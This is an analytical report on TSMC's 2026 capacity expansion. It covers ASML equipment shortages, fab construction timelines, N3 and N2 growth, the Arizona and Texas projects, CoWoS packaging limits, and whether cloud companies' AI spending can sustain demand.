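TSMC's strongest competitors for tools are the memory makers, mainly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. In July, ASML forecast that its system sales to memory makers would grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with more than 25% for advanced logic, the category that includes TSMC. Memory makers accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter.

Memory makers need more machines partly because they are adding capacity for both high-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM, whose prices have risen sharply. They are also using EUV for more layers of each wafer, often where one EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures. Because the two increases multiply, a memory maker that processed 20% more wafers and went from four EUV layers to six would need 80% more EUV exposures (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8).

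TSMC can benefit when a machine goes to a memory maker, because the accelerators TSMC makes need high-bandwidth memory. But memory makers are also expanding to make other products, and TSMC gains much less from those.

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, so they compete with TSMC only for other tools. Samsung and Intel, TSMC's rivals in advanced chips, need the same low-NA EUV machines.

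SEMI forecasts record spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs in 2027, a total that includes both memory and logic. The forecast doesn't measure how much more equipment chipmakers would buy if suppliers could deliver it.

### TSMC's statements in July and October

On 16 July, Wendell Huang told analysts that TSMC always works with its tool suppliers well in advance, and concluded that "we do not foresee any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans." In October, according to 张, he again said that TSMC works with suppliers early, but began with "although equipment supply is tight." The transcript of his prepared October remarks does not include the earlier sentence about bottlenecks.

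Huang's two statements can both be true. In July he was talking about TSMC's own plans, and in October about the supply of equipment. A large customer that orders early can receive its equipment on time while others wait. TSMC also makes its plans knowing roughly what suppliers can deliver, so it could carry them out on schedule and still build less than its customers want.

Even so, the July statement was too reassuring, because Wei had named equipment as a bottleneck only six weeks earlier. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC described equipment supply in October as "still" tight, which would mean it had been tight before. "Still" may be the reporter's word, but it fits what Wei said in June.

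Supply also seems to have tightened over the summer. Between the same two rounds of earnings calls, ASML went from saying that its capacity matched demand to saying that it would not. Companies prepare these remarks carefully, so Huang probably changed the wording on purpose.

Neither statement shows how many tools TSMC lacks. EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026) links TSMC's unchanged budget to equipment constraints, but TSMC didn't give that reason itself. The article also notes that TSMC's orders can't be inferred with certainty from ASML's outlook.

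### Why suppliers are slow to expand

A year before it warned of a shortage, ASML was worried about weak sales. In October 2025, it said only that it did not expect sales in 2026 to be lower than in 2025 (ASML, 2025). According to van Gerven (2025), Fouquet was keeping expectations down because Chinese customers were buying less after two boom years. ASML then raised its forecast four times, including in April 2026 (ASML, 2026).

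| Date of forecast | ASML's expected sales in 2026 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not below 2025 (€32.7 billion) |
| January 2026 | €34–39 billion |
| April 2026 | €36–40 billion |
| July 2026 | €43–45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44–45 billion |

The midpoint of ASML's latest range is 36% above 2025 sales and 22% above January's midpoint. That is a fast increase for a company whose machines take so long to build, but TSMC's forecast of its equipment needs nearly doubled in about half a year. In January, ASML thought its 2026 sales would depend mainly on how quickly customers finished their new fabs, so it had little reason to prepare for a shortage of its own machines.

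Toolmakers also have reason to be cautious about expanding, because sales fell sharply after earlier booms. Equipment sales fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com boom. By SEMI's count, worldwide sales fell from about $43 billion in 2007 to $16 billion in 2009, and ASML's sales fell from €3.8 billion to €1.6 billion. The market recovered to about $40 billion in 2010, but a supplier that had doubled its factory in 2007 would still have had to pay for the empty half for years.

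Recent downturns have been milder. Equipment sales barely fell in 2023, when purchases by Chinese chipmakers made up for cuts elsewhere. But individual customers can still cut spending sharply, and TSMC spent 16% less in 2023 than in 2022.

Suppose a company that makes parts for ASML can spend €100 million on a factory that earns €30 million a year while it is busy. The company would recover its money in about three years and four months. If demand falls after two years, it loses €40 million, unless it can use the building for something else. It also has to decide years before the first sale. Zeiss, for example, broke ground in Oberkochen in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

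Toolmakers also earn less from an additional machine than their customers do. At ASML's overall gross margin of about 57%, a €240 million machine brings in a one-time gross profit of about €137 million, plus later service income. TSMC can use the machine to make wafers for many years. TSMC therefore loses more than ASML when a machine is unavailable, but ASML and its suppliers would bear most of the cost if they built an equipment factory that turned out to be unnecessary. This gives them a reason to build less capacity than TSMC would like.

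Customers can take over part of that risk. In 2012, when EUV was still in development, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and to contribute €1.38 billion to its research. In 2026, customers are mostly ordering earlier instead. By July, ASML had received a significant number of EUV orders for 2028, which Dassen said was further ahead than the company had seen in many years. Some customers have since asked about 2029 and 2030 but have not yet placed orders for those years.

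ASML's customers are ordering early. They generally expect industry demand to exceed supply until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). A chipmaker that expects this has a reason to reserve machines before it is sure it needs them, because it can't count on getting them later. ASML therefore has to consider that some of the demand it can't meet may result from the shortage itself. It was nevertheless preparing for 110 EUV machines in 2028 before it had orders for that many.

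## How TSMC adds capacity and how long it takes

TSMC needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to raise production to the planned level, Wei said in the company's April earnings call. At that pace, a fab begun in mid-2026 would open between mid-2028 and mid-2029 and reach full production between mid-2029 and mid-2031. TSMC can get more wafers sooner only from fabs it already has.

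### Finished buildings, equipped fabs and good yield

A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can start each month at a given node. Newer nodes usually need more steps per wafer, so the same machines can process fewer wafers.

A finished fab building has no capacity. When construction ends, TSMC has a cleanroom with filtered air, power, and pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. The fab gains capacity when the tools for every step are installed and running. Even then it may produce few chips that TSMC can sell, because that also depends on yield, the share of dies that work. If a fab starts *W* wafers a month with *N* dies on each, and the yield is *Y*, it makes

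*W* × *N* × *Y*

working dies a month. A simple estimate of yield is *Y* = e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of fatal defects per unit of area.

Suppose a new fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, each with 65 AI dies of 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², 45% of the dies work and the fab makes about 584,000 good ones a month. If its engineers halve the defects, the yield rises to 67% and output to about 871,000, which is 49% more chips from the same tools. For a phone processor of 1 cm², the same improvement would add only 5%. The formula exaggerates the difference somewhat, because designers of large chips include spare circuits, but makers of AI chips still gain the most when a new fab improves its yield.

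TSMC can get good yields far from Taiwan. Wei said on the company's January call that the yield and defect density of the first Arizona fab were almost equal to those in Taiwan.

### The timeline of a new fab

TSMC's second fab in Arizona has gone through most of the stages. The dates from the third quarter of 2027 onward are plans, and the last one is based on Wei's general figure of one to two years.

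| Stage | What TSMC does | Second Arizona fab |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Puts up the building, the cleanroom and the supply lines | Under way by December 2022, complete by January 2026 |
| Tool installation | Moves in the machines, connects them and tests each one | From the second half of 2026 |
| Qualification | Runs test wafers and adjusts the process until the chips match those from an existing fab | Before volume production |
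| Volume production | Makes wafers for customers in quantity | From the third quarter of 2027 |
| Full output | Adds tools and wafers until it reaches the planned capacity | Between late 2028 and late 2029 |

Volume production will begin almost five years after the start of construction. This is longer than Wei's rule suggests, partly because TSMC changed its plans. It first aimed for production in 2026, postponed it to 2028, then brought it forward as AI demand grew. Even with customers pressing for wafers, volume production will begin at least 18 months after the building's completion. Wei doesn't say whether he counts tool installation as part of building a fab or ramping it up, so the total of three to five years is approximate.

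In TSMC's July call, Wei said that developing A14, building the capacity for it and ramping it up takes five to seven years. That period includes research on the process, much of which TSMC does before and during construction, so it is not in addition to the time it takes to build a fab.

These lead times explain why Wei said in January that the year's spending would contribute "almost none" to output in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. TSMC was spending for 2028 and 2029, when he hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow.

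The small contribution in 2027 comes from money TSMC spends late in a fab's timeline. For example, a tool it buys in 2026 for the second Arizona fab can process customers' wafers in the second half of 2027, while concrete it pours in 2026 for a new site can't add output before 2028. The $8 billion TSMC added to the budget in July does little to change this, except where it pays for equipment that fits into existing buildings.

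### Getting more wafers from existing fabs

Wei said in January that TSMC would concentrate on productivity in 2026 and 2027. It has three main methods for raising productivity, and it wants to use them above all to expand capacity at the N3 node.

TSMC is converting N5 tools in Tainan to make N3 wafers. The two nodes use many of the same kinds of machines, so engineers can keep much of an N5 line, change the settings on those machines and add the other tools N3 needs. This avoids years of construction, but TSMC gets fewer N3 wafers than the N5 wafers it gives up. Suppose a line can make 30,000 N5 wafers a month with 15 EUV exposures each. If N3 needs 20 exposures, the same EUV machines can handle only 22,500 wafers a month.

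Converting N5 capacity to N3 also leaves less for other AI chips, since Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are made on N5-generation processes. Conversion makes most sense when customers are already moving their new designs to N3.

TSMC also shares work among its N7, N5 and N3 fabs. If an N3 fab is short of a type of machine and an N7 fab has spare time on one, the N7 fab can do some of the steps for N3 wafers. TSMC hasn't published which steps it moves, but the upper layers of metal wiring are likely candidates because their patterns are coarser and don't need the newest tools. Sharing stops helping once the older fabs are full.

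The third method is to get more wafers from each tool, for example by shortening maintenance or running fewer test wafers. Wei said in January that TSMC's use of AI in its fabs had improved productivity by 1 or 2% at no cost. TSMC shipped about 15 million wafers in 2025, so a 1 to 2% gain would be 150,000 to 300,000 more wafers a year, or 12,500 to 25,000 a month. The benefit is smaller if some of the improvement is at nodes that aren't in short supply.

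TSMC seems to have gained a good deal of extra N3 output in this way, judging by its revenue. Based on N3's share of wafer revenue, N3 revenue grew by about 29% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while N5 revenue stayed flat. None of TSMC's new N3 fabs had opened yet, so the growth must have come from existing ones. Higher prices, or wafers that TSMC had started in earlier quarters, may explain part of the growth.

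TSMC is freeing up old buildings as well. In April it said it would wind down Fab 2 and Fab 5, which process smaller wafers, and use the space to support its leading-edge business.

### What TSMC is building

At the September panel, Hou said that TSMC used to build four or five fabs at once and was now building almost 20, according to Cailianshe's *台积电历史性扩张* (2026). He counted 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

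Wei gave the same breakdown in October, but the article 张 published gives two different totals. In the transcript, Wei mentions nearly 20 fabs under construction, while the summary above it gives the number as nearly 25 projects. The lower figure is more likely to be right for fabs, since it matches the breakdown and Hou's count. The higher one may include other facilities or be a mistake.

Even "nearly 20" probably includes some fabs on which little work has been done. In July, Wei said TSMC was building the 13 in Taiwan "over the next several years," so they may not all be under construction now. The 13 also include packaging plants, which don't add wafer capacity. And TSMC won't make AI chips at one of its projects abroad, in Dresden, Germany, as Stan (2026) points out in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*. A fourfold increase in construction sites therefore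 doesn't mean that TSMC is adding AI chip capacity four times as fast.

#### New N3 fabs

TSMC is expanding N3 capacity, whereas it used to stop adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target and put new fabs on the next node. Wei said in January that the newest nodes now keep attracting second and third waves of customers, so demand for them lasts longer. In April, TSMC announced three more N3 fabs, and in October it added a fourth.

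| N3 fab | Status in October 2026 | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

The second new Tainan fab is due to start production 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it. That is too soon for a fab starting from an empty site, which takes two to three years by Wei's rule. TSMC must have begun work on the building earlier, perhaps for another purpose, or be using an existing one.

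TSMC changed its plan for the Kumamoto fab after construction had begun. In January, with the building under way, it said the choice of technology would depend on its customers. By April it had settled on N3. Choosing the node late is useful when demand is uncertain, but it works only if the cleanroom suits the newer tools.

#### N2 and A14

TSMC builds its newest node in Taiwan first, because the production engineers have to work closely with the research teams. It is expanding N2 in stages in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. In October it said the annual capacity of the N2 family, which includes the improved versions N2P and A16, would more than double in 2027.

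TSMC had earlier expected slower growth. A chart from its technology symposium showed N2 capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. When a Goldman Sachs analyst cited the chart in July, Wei replied that the figure was "bigger" now. At 70% a year, capacity would be 2.9 times as large after two years. If it instead doubles in the first year and then grows by 70%, it will be 3.4 times as large.

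Annual capacity is the sum of monthly capacity over the year, so some of the growth in 2027 will come from tools that TSMC installs in 2026. TSMC doesn't publish its N2 capacity, but suppose, for illustration, that it rises steadily from 20,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 80,000 at the end, for an average of 50,000. If TSMC then added nothing, annual capacity would still rise by 60% in 2027. To double annual capacity in 2027, TSMC would have to raise monthly capacity steadily to 120,000 by the end of that year, 50% more than at the start.

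TSMC has also begun to prepare capacity for A14. It plans to start risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In risk production, it makes early wafers for customers who accept that the process isn't fully proven.

### Arizona

The first Arizona fab has been in volume production since the end of 2024. In January 2026, TSMC was building the third fab and applying for permits to build the fourth and its first packaging plant there. It had also just bought a second large piece of land nearby.

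In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The added money is for N2 and newer nodes as well as packaging. Wei said it would probably pay for "four or more" additional fabs, including packaging plants. That comes to an average of at most $25 billion each.

TSMC has said about 30% of its capacity for N2 and newer nodes will be in Arizona once the whole site is complete. When an analyst asked in January how soon it would reach that share, Wei gave no date. Each wafer costs more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan, which lowers gross margin, but Wei said American AI customers were asking for more production in the United States.

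### The Texas plan

On 15 October, Wei confirmed that TSMC was considering sites outside Arizona and had sent teams to Texas. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) then reported on documents that describe a $45 billion project with two fabs in Sherman, north of Dallas. The documents don't name the manufacturer. The cost of $22.5 billion per fab would fit TSMC, but also other makers of advanced chips.

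The evidence for a site in Brazos County is much stronger, because TSMC applied for a Texas tax incentive there under its own name. It applied on 23 November for a site of more than 3,200 acres, according to *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠* (謝, 2026). TSMC told the press that the plan wasn't final and that it had filed the documents to keep communication with the local community open.

Downing (2026) reports in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* that the Texas project would cost $22.6 billion and make chips on N2 or a newer node from 2031. Construction would run from 2027 to 2031, according to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026). That is at least as long as Wei's rule allows for a new fab, so TSMC doesn't seem to be planning the project to relieve the present shortage quickly.

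The application also gives a rare breakdown of what a TSMC fab costs. Tools and equipment make up $14 billion, or 62% of the total. That is within the 50 to 70% range used earlier to estimate equipment's share of the whole company's budget, though the company-wide share may differ. TSMC has budgeted most of the $14 billion for 2030, the year before production starts, so the Texas project explains almost none of the rise in its 2026 equipment forecast.

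The state comptroller has since recommended the application, and the College Station school district will hold a public hearing on it on 10 December, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026). *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) describes Arizona as on the back burner for further expansion. That seems to refer to growth beyond the $265 billion plan, which TSMC hasn't withdrawn.

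### The talks with Terafab

TSMC is also discussing the use of Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Grimes County, next to Brazos County. The first phase would cost more than $16.8 billion, according to *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (Zhang, 2026). Intel joined the project in April. That month, Wei described Intel and Tesla as both customers and competitors, and said there were "no shortcuts" to building a foundry.

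Musk and TSMC have publicly disagreed about who would run Terafab. Musk said on 7 October that his companies would build and run it, and that TSMC might sublease part of it but would have no larger role. A week later, Wei said several arrangements were possible but "the fab has to be run by TSMC." Both conditions could be met if TSMC ran only the part it leased. TSMC has a strong reason to insist on running the fab, since it would otherwise have to bring its manufacturing methods into a factory where Intel, a direct rival, is a partner.

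Wei said in October that the talks had reached no firm conclusion. Even an agreement wouldn't produce chips soon. The governor of Texas announced the Grimes County site only in August 2026, so there is no finished cleanroom for TSMC to rent. By Wei's rule, even a building begun that month wouldn't be ready before the second half of 2028, and TSMC would then still have to ramp up production.

### Packaging as a separate limit

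A shortage of packaging capacity can limit the output of AI accelerators even if TSMC makes more wafers. In July, Wei said the gap between demand and capacity was "bigger" in packaging, apparently meaning bigger than in wafer production. He also welcomed EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel, because customers who use it can buy more wafers from TSMC without waiting for its packaging lines.

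TSMC doesn't publish its capacity for CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI chips. In 2025, analysts mostly estimated that this capacity would be 70,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, and many expected about 100,000 or more by the end of 2026. These forecasts predate TSMC's 2026 budget increases, so they are only a rough guide to its current capacity.

The number of wafers also becomes less informative as packages grow. TSMC builds the layer that connects the processor and memory on 300 mm wafers, each with an area of about 70,700 mm². A single lithographic exposure covers at most 858 mm². The table shows the maximum number of packages per wafer based on area alone. The real numbers are lower because rectangular packages leave unused space at the wafer's round edge.

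| Package size, in exposures | Area, mm² | Most packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (in mass production) | 4,290 | 16 |
| 9 (in development) | 7,722 | 9 |
| 14 (in development) | 12,012 | 5 |

If customers moved from the smallest of these packages to the largest, TSMC would need about three times as many CoWoS wafers to make the same number of packages. It could double its CoWoS capacity and still ship fewer packages, although each would hold more chips and so provide more computing power.

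To reduce the waste, TSMC is developing CoPoS (chip on panel on substrate), which uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. In April it was building a pilot line, and Wei expected production "a couple of years later." CoPoS is therefore unlikely to relieve the shortage before 2028. Until then, TSMC depends mainly on adding CoWoS lines, including those in the new packaging plants in Taiwan, and on other companies' packaging.

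### The shortage of construction workers

Hou told the September panel that the biggest constraint on TSMC's expansion was a shortage of construction workers, Cailianshe reports. Equipment suppliers were also under pressure to deliver. Most coverage of his speech, however, was about equipment.

The worker shortage comes from building so many sites at once. If each fab needs as many workers as before, building 18 or 19 at once takes about four times as many workers as building four or five. The true increase is probably smaller, because the projects are at different stages and a packaging plant may need fewer workers. But most of the sites are in Taiwan, where they compete for the same contractors, and many of the jobs need special skills, such as installing pipes for toxic gases and very pure water without leaks or contamination.

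TSMC has had this problem before. In July 2023 it postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers skilled in installing chipmaking equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help, and production began at the end of 2024 after all. TSMC now plans 13 fabs in Taiwan, so it can spare fewer experienced technicians.

If a shortage of workers delays a cleanroom by six months, faster delivery of tools from ASML would add no wafers. TSMC doesn't publish whether a shortage of workers or of tools is holding back each fab. In April, when an analyst suggested that cleanroom space was a constraint, Wei answered that TSMC was trying to speed up both construction and tool deliveries.

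## Whether the demand behind the orders will last

Many readers take TSMC's spending as proof that demand for AI chips is durable, because a careful company wouldn't otherwise risk so much money. After the July results, analysts wrote in Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings* that the higher budget and revenue forecast ease concerns about how long AI growth will last. The argument has four premises:

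- TSMC invests only against demand it has checked.
- Its customers' forecasts reflect what the cloud companies will buy.
- The cloud companies can keep paying.
- The use of AI will earn the money back.

Most of TSMC's 2026 spending will not add output until 2028, and TSMC depreciates a tool over about five years once it is in use. Even if order books for 2027 are full, the spending will pay off only if demand is high from around 2028 to 2032.

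### What TSMC checks

When a JPMorgan analyst raised the possibility of an AI bubble on TSMC's January call, Wei answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." He had spent three or four months talking to customers and all the cloud companies. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their business, and he checked their finances and found them "very rich." TSMC also looked into the supply of electricity, turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

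TSMC has since checked demand more directly. In July, Wei said the company was following the progress of individual data centers so that its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to inspect construction and power supply at American data centers, according to 张. Wei said the reports were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC also considers the cloud companies' spending plans and finances, 박 reports, and it estimates that demand still exceeds supply.

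Much of the early evidence came from the buyers. One cloud company told Wei that it had begun work on its power supply five or six years earlier, and asked him to concentrate on chips because they were the bottleneck. A company short of chips has reason to say this even if its power supply is uncertain. The October inspections are better evidence, because an engineer can see whether a building has a grid connection without relying on the owner's word. TSMC hasn't published how many sites its teams visited or whether it changed any plans as a result.

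The inspections are also little help in judging demand for the years when the new tools will be running. A data center far enough along to inspect in October 2026 will probably take most of its first chips in 2027 or 2028, and TSMC will make many of those chips with tools it already has. For later years, TSMC has to rely on its customers' product plans and its own judgment.

Wei is less certain about future demand than many readers infer from his budget. When a JPMorgan analyst asked him in January how long the boom could last, he said he did not know whether there would be three to five good years in a row. In July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

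Investors also risk counting the same evidence twice. Morningstar's analysts attribute July's budget increase to the cloud companies' higher budgets for 2027. If they are right, an investor who already knows the cloud companies' plans learns little more from TSMC's budget, except that TSMC examined those plans and believed them.

### The $100 billion plan of 2021

TSMC also worked closely with its customers before the last downturn. In April 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, it announced that it would invest $100 billion over three years. It said then that 5G and high-performance computing were driving a structural increase in demand, and it used almost the same words in 2026, with AI added. The table uses TSMC's results to compare the budget it set each January with what followed.

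| Year | Capital budget in January, US$ billion | Actual capex, US$ billion | Revenue, US$ billion | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–28 | 30.0 | 56.8 | +25% |
| 2022 | 40–44 | 36.3 | 75.9 | +34% |
| 2023 | 32–36 | 30.4 | 69.3 | −9% |

In October 2022, TSMC cut that year's capital budget to about $36 billion, 14% below the midpoint of the range it had given in January. It attributed about half of the cut to a weaker demand outlook and the other half to late tool deliveries. On the same day, it reported record quarterly revenue of $20.2 billion. Three quarters later, quarterly revenue had fallen 22% to $15.7 billion. Even in January 2023, TSMC did not foresee the size of the fall and still expected slight growth for the year.

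The cause was a surplus of chips for phones and PCs. Device makers had bought for a boom that ended in 2022, and they used up their stocks before ordering more. TSMC knew about the stockpiling. Its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told *Time* in 2021 that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in finished products. But the company couldn't tell from this when its customers would stop buying.

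The plan still worked out. TSMC spent nearly all of the $100 billion, and its 2026 revenue will be about three times its 2021 revenue. Some of this was luck, because much of the growth came from AI accelerators, which few people expected to become so important when TSMC made the plan. The N5 capacity it had built largely for phone processors turned out to suit Nvidia's GPUs. If AI demand falls in 2028, there may be no other product to fill the fabs.

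TSMC checks demand before it invests, but its revenue still fell in 2022–2023. The same percentage fall would take quarterly revenue from the $53.3 billion it expects at the end of 2026 to about $41 billion, roughly the level of mid-2026. TSMC would easily survive that, though its depreciation would be much higher by then.

The current checks are more reliable than in 2021, when phone and PC chips passed through many distributors and device makers, any of which could stockpile them unnoticed. Most AI accelerators go to a limited number of large data centers whose owners TSMC knows, so a large stock of unused ones would be harder to hide.

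### Duplicate orders

In a shortage, customers may order more than they need. A buyer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive 60% of its order can ask for 167. If every buyer does this, the supplier can fill only 36% of the orders, which gives buyers reason to inflate them further. Once supply catches up, the extra orders disappear, even though buyers' needs haven't changed.

Duplicate demand can also arise without exaggeration. Suppose a cloud company plans one data center and isn't sure which accelerators it can get in time. It reserves GPUs from Nvidia and also plans to use its own chip, which Broadcom is helping to design. Both suppliers include the data center in the forecasts they send to TSMC, which then sees demand for two. This is one way that true statements from every customer can add up to the wrong total, as Wei said they do.

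TSMC is well placed to notice such overlaps because it manufactures nearly all the competing chips. It can ask the cloud company for its total needs and compare the answer with the chip designers' forecasts. It can also check the forecasts against a data center's power supply. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run 50,000 of them. Forecasts of 90,000 accelerators for that site would include at least 40,000 that it couldn't use.

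The published evidence isn't enough to determine how much duplicate ordering remains. Wei said in October that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply" (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*). He also said that customers were still raising their requests and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). 박 reports a firmer statement from the same call, that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Customers would raise their requests during a shortage if their demand were growing, but also if they were ordering twice.

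TSMC allows for this in its own estimate of demand. The estimate is probably reliable for 2027, because the data centers needing chips that year are already at least building sites. It is less reliable for 2029, because it may count data centers for which no one has bought the land yet.

### Dependence on a few buyers

Even accurate forecasts can change quickly if they come from a few companies. Suppose four cloud companies each buy 20% of the accelerators TSMC makes. If one of them halves its purchases, TSMC loses 10% of its accelerator sales. Accelerators probably brought in 21% to 42% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it would lose 2% to 4% of its revenue. If all four halved their purchases, it would lose 8% to 17%.

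The second case is more worrying, and it is plausible. The large cloud companies compete with one another and read the same evidence about AI. Each has raised its spending partly to avoid falling behind the others, so if one cut back without losing customers, the rest would have less reason to keep raising theirs.

Wei responds that many new companies are entering the AI industry, including AI developers and "neoclouds," younger companies that rent out AI computing power. They make TSMC less dependent on its largest, richest buyers, but many earn little profit and rely on lenders and investors, so TSMC would face a greater risk of customers running out of money.

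In July an analyst from Arete Research noted that some of TSMC's customers were investing in the companies that buy their chips. If a chip designer invests $1 billion in a neocloud and the neocloud spends it on the designer's accelerators, the sale is real, but it doesn't show that the neocloud could have paid without the investment. Wei said TSMC has so far made no such arrangements. If one of these buyers failed, TSMC would therefore lose the orders but no loans or investments.

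Morningstar's analysts thought the market was too worried about such financing. They conceded that an Nvidia revenue-sharing scheme "may sound alarming," but said neoclouds spend far less than companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent. If so, TSMC's prospects depend mainly on whether the largest cloud companies can keep paying.

### Whether the cloud companies can keep paying

The table shows what the four largest spent in 2025, how much cash their operations brought in, and what they planned at the start of 2026. The figures come from the results they published in January and February 2026. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figures are the sums of four quarters, and its 2026 figure assumes it keeps spending at the rate of the last quarter of 2025.

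| Company | Capex in 2025, US$ billion | Cash from operations in 2025, US$ billion | Capex planned for 2026 in early 2026, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131 | 140 | About 200 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 165 | 175–185 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 160 | About 150 |
| Meta | 72 | 116 | 115–135 |
| Total | 412 | 581 | About 655 |

In 2025 the four companies paid for all their capex with cash from operations and had about $170 billion left. Their planned capex for 2026 was 59% higher than in 2025 and exceeded their 2025 cash from operations by about 13%. Cash from operations should grow in 2026, but the companies also pay dividends, buy back shares and acquire other firms. At this pace of spending, they have to cut those payments, use their savings or borrow.

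Alphabet's planned spending was about 9% above its 2025 cash from operations, and Amazon's was 43% above. Microsoft could still cover its spending. By July the cloud companies were raising their 2027 budgets, according to Morningstar, so the pressure on their cash won't end soon.

A company that borrows isn't necessarily in trouble. Suppose a cloud company borrows $100 billion for servers that last five years. Depreciation costs it $20 billion a year, and interest at 5% costs another $5 billion at first. If the rate rose to 7%, its yearly cost would rise 8%, from $25 billion to $27 billion. A company with Microsoft's finances can bear that, and the income from the servers matters much more to it than the interest rate. Higher rates are a greater danger to neoclouds, because lenders may refuse them new loans.

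Some of the borrowing is also hard to see. In October 2025, Meta set up a $27 billion venture for a data center in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of it, and Meta leases the buildings. The venture borrows most of the money itself. Meta can leave after four years, but it has guaranteed part of the buildings' value, so it could face a large bill if it does. Investors who look only at Meta's capex and debt will underestimate what it has committed to AI.

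The four companies can probably keep spending at their planned 2026 level for some years because their other businesses are so profitable. They are much less likely to be able to keep raising it by half every year. Another such increase would take the total to almost $1 trillion in 2027, far more than their operations brought in during 2025. TSMC needs at least some growth because it is building for a larger market than today's.

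### The fall in AI shares since October

Investors have become less confident that AI spending will pay off. On 15 October, TSMC's shares dropped despite its record profit (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*). Shares in Samsung, SK Hynix, Tokyo Electron and other chip companies also fell sharply that day, 박 reports. Investors were worried about returns on AI spending, the availability of financing, higher American interest rates and calls to slow down AI development.

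The worst day came three weeks later, on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) also cites concern that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq dropped again on 4 December to 24,187, according to Xinhua, slightly below its close on 5 November.

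Such falls have not reliably predicted TSMC's sales. The PHLX index lost about a third of its value in 2022, and TSMC's revenue fell the next year. But the index also lost more than a third between July 2024 and April 2025, and TSMC's revenue still grew by 36% in 2025.

Lower share prices can nevertheless reduce demand by making it harder for companies to raise money. If a company's share price falls by 25%, it has to sell a third more new shares to raise the same amount. This matters for neoclouds and AI developers, the new buyers that were supposed to make TSMC less dependent on large buyers. It hardly affects Microsoft, which doesn't need to sell shares to buy chips.

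TSMC said in October that it had seen no sign of weaker demand, but most of the fall came after that. It has since applied for the Texas tax incentive, which is weak evidence that it is still confident, because the plan isn't final.

### Whether AI will earn the money back

TSMC's inspectors can confirm that a data center has power, but not that it will make a profit. Wei's evidence on profits is what the cloud companies showed him and TSMC's own small productivity gain from using AI. The cloud companies' sales partly support him. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business reported revenue growth of 24%, Microsoft's Azure 39% and Google Cloud 48%. Customers were paying for more computing, though these figures don't separate AI from ordinary cloud services.

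A rough calculation shows how much revenue the spending requires. Suppose a company spends $100 billion, of which $60 billion goes to servers that last five years and $40 billion to buildings and power equipment that last 20. It pays $6 billion a year for electricity and other running costs, and its investors want a return of 10%.

| Yearly cost | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Depreciation of servers | 12 |
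| Depreciation of buildings and power equipment | 2 |
| Electricity and other running costs | 6 |
| Return to investors | 10 |
| **Revenue needed** | **30** |

By this estimate, the $655 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026 would have to bring in almost $200 billion a year. If they spent the same amount every year for five years, the total would have to bring in almost $1 trillion a year. The true requirement is lower because some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary computing. The companies can also recover their spending on AI through higher advertising sales or lower costs, without selling an AI service. But if servers became outdated after three years instead of five, the company in the example would need $38 billion a year instead of $30 billion.

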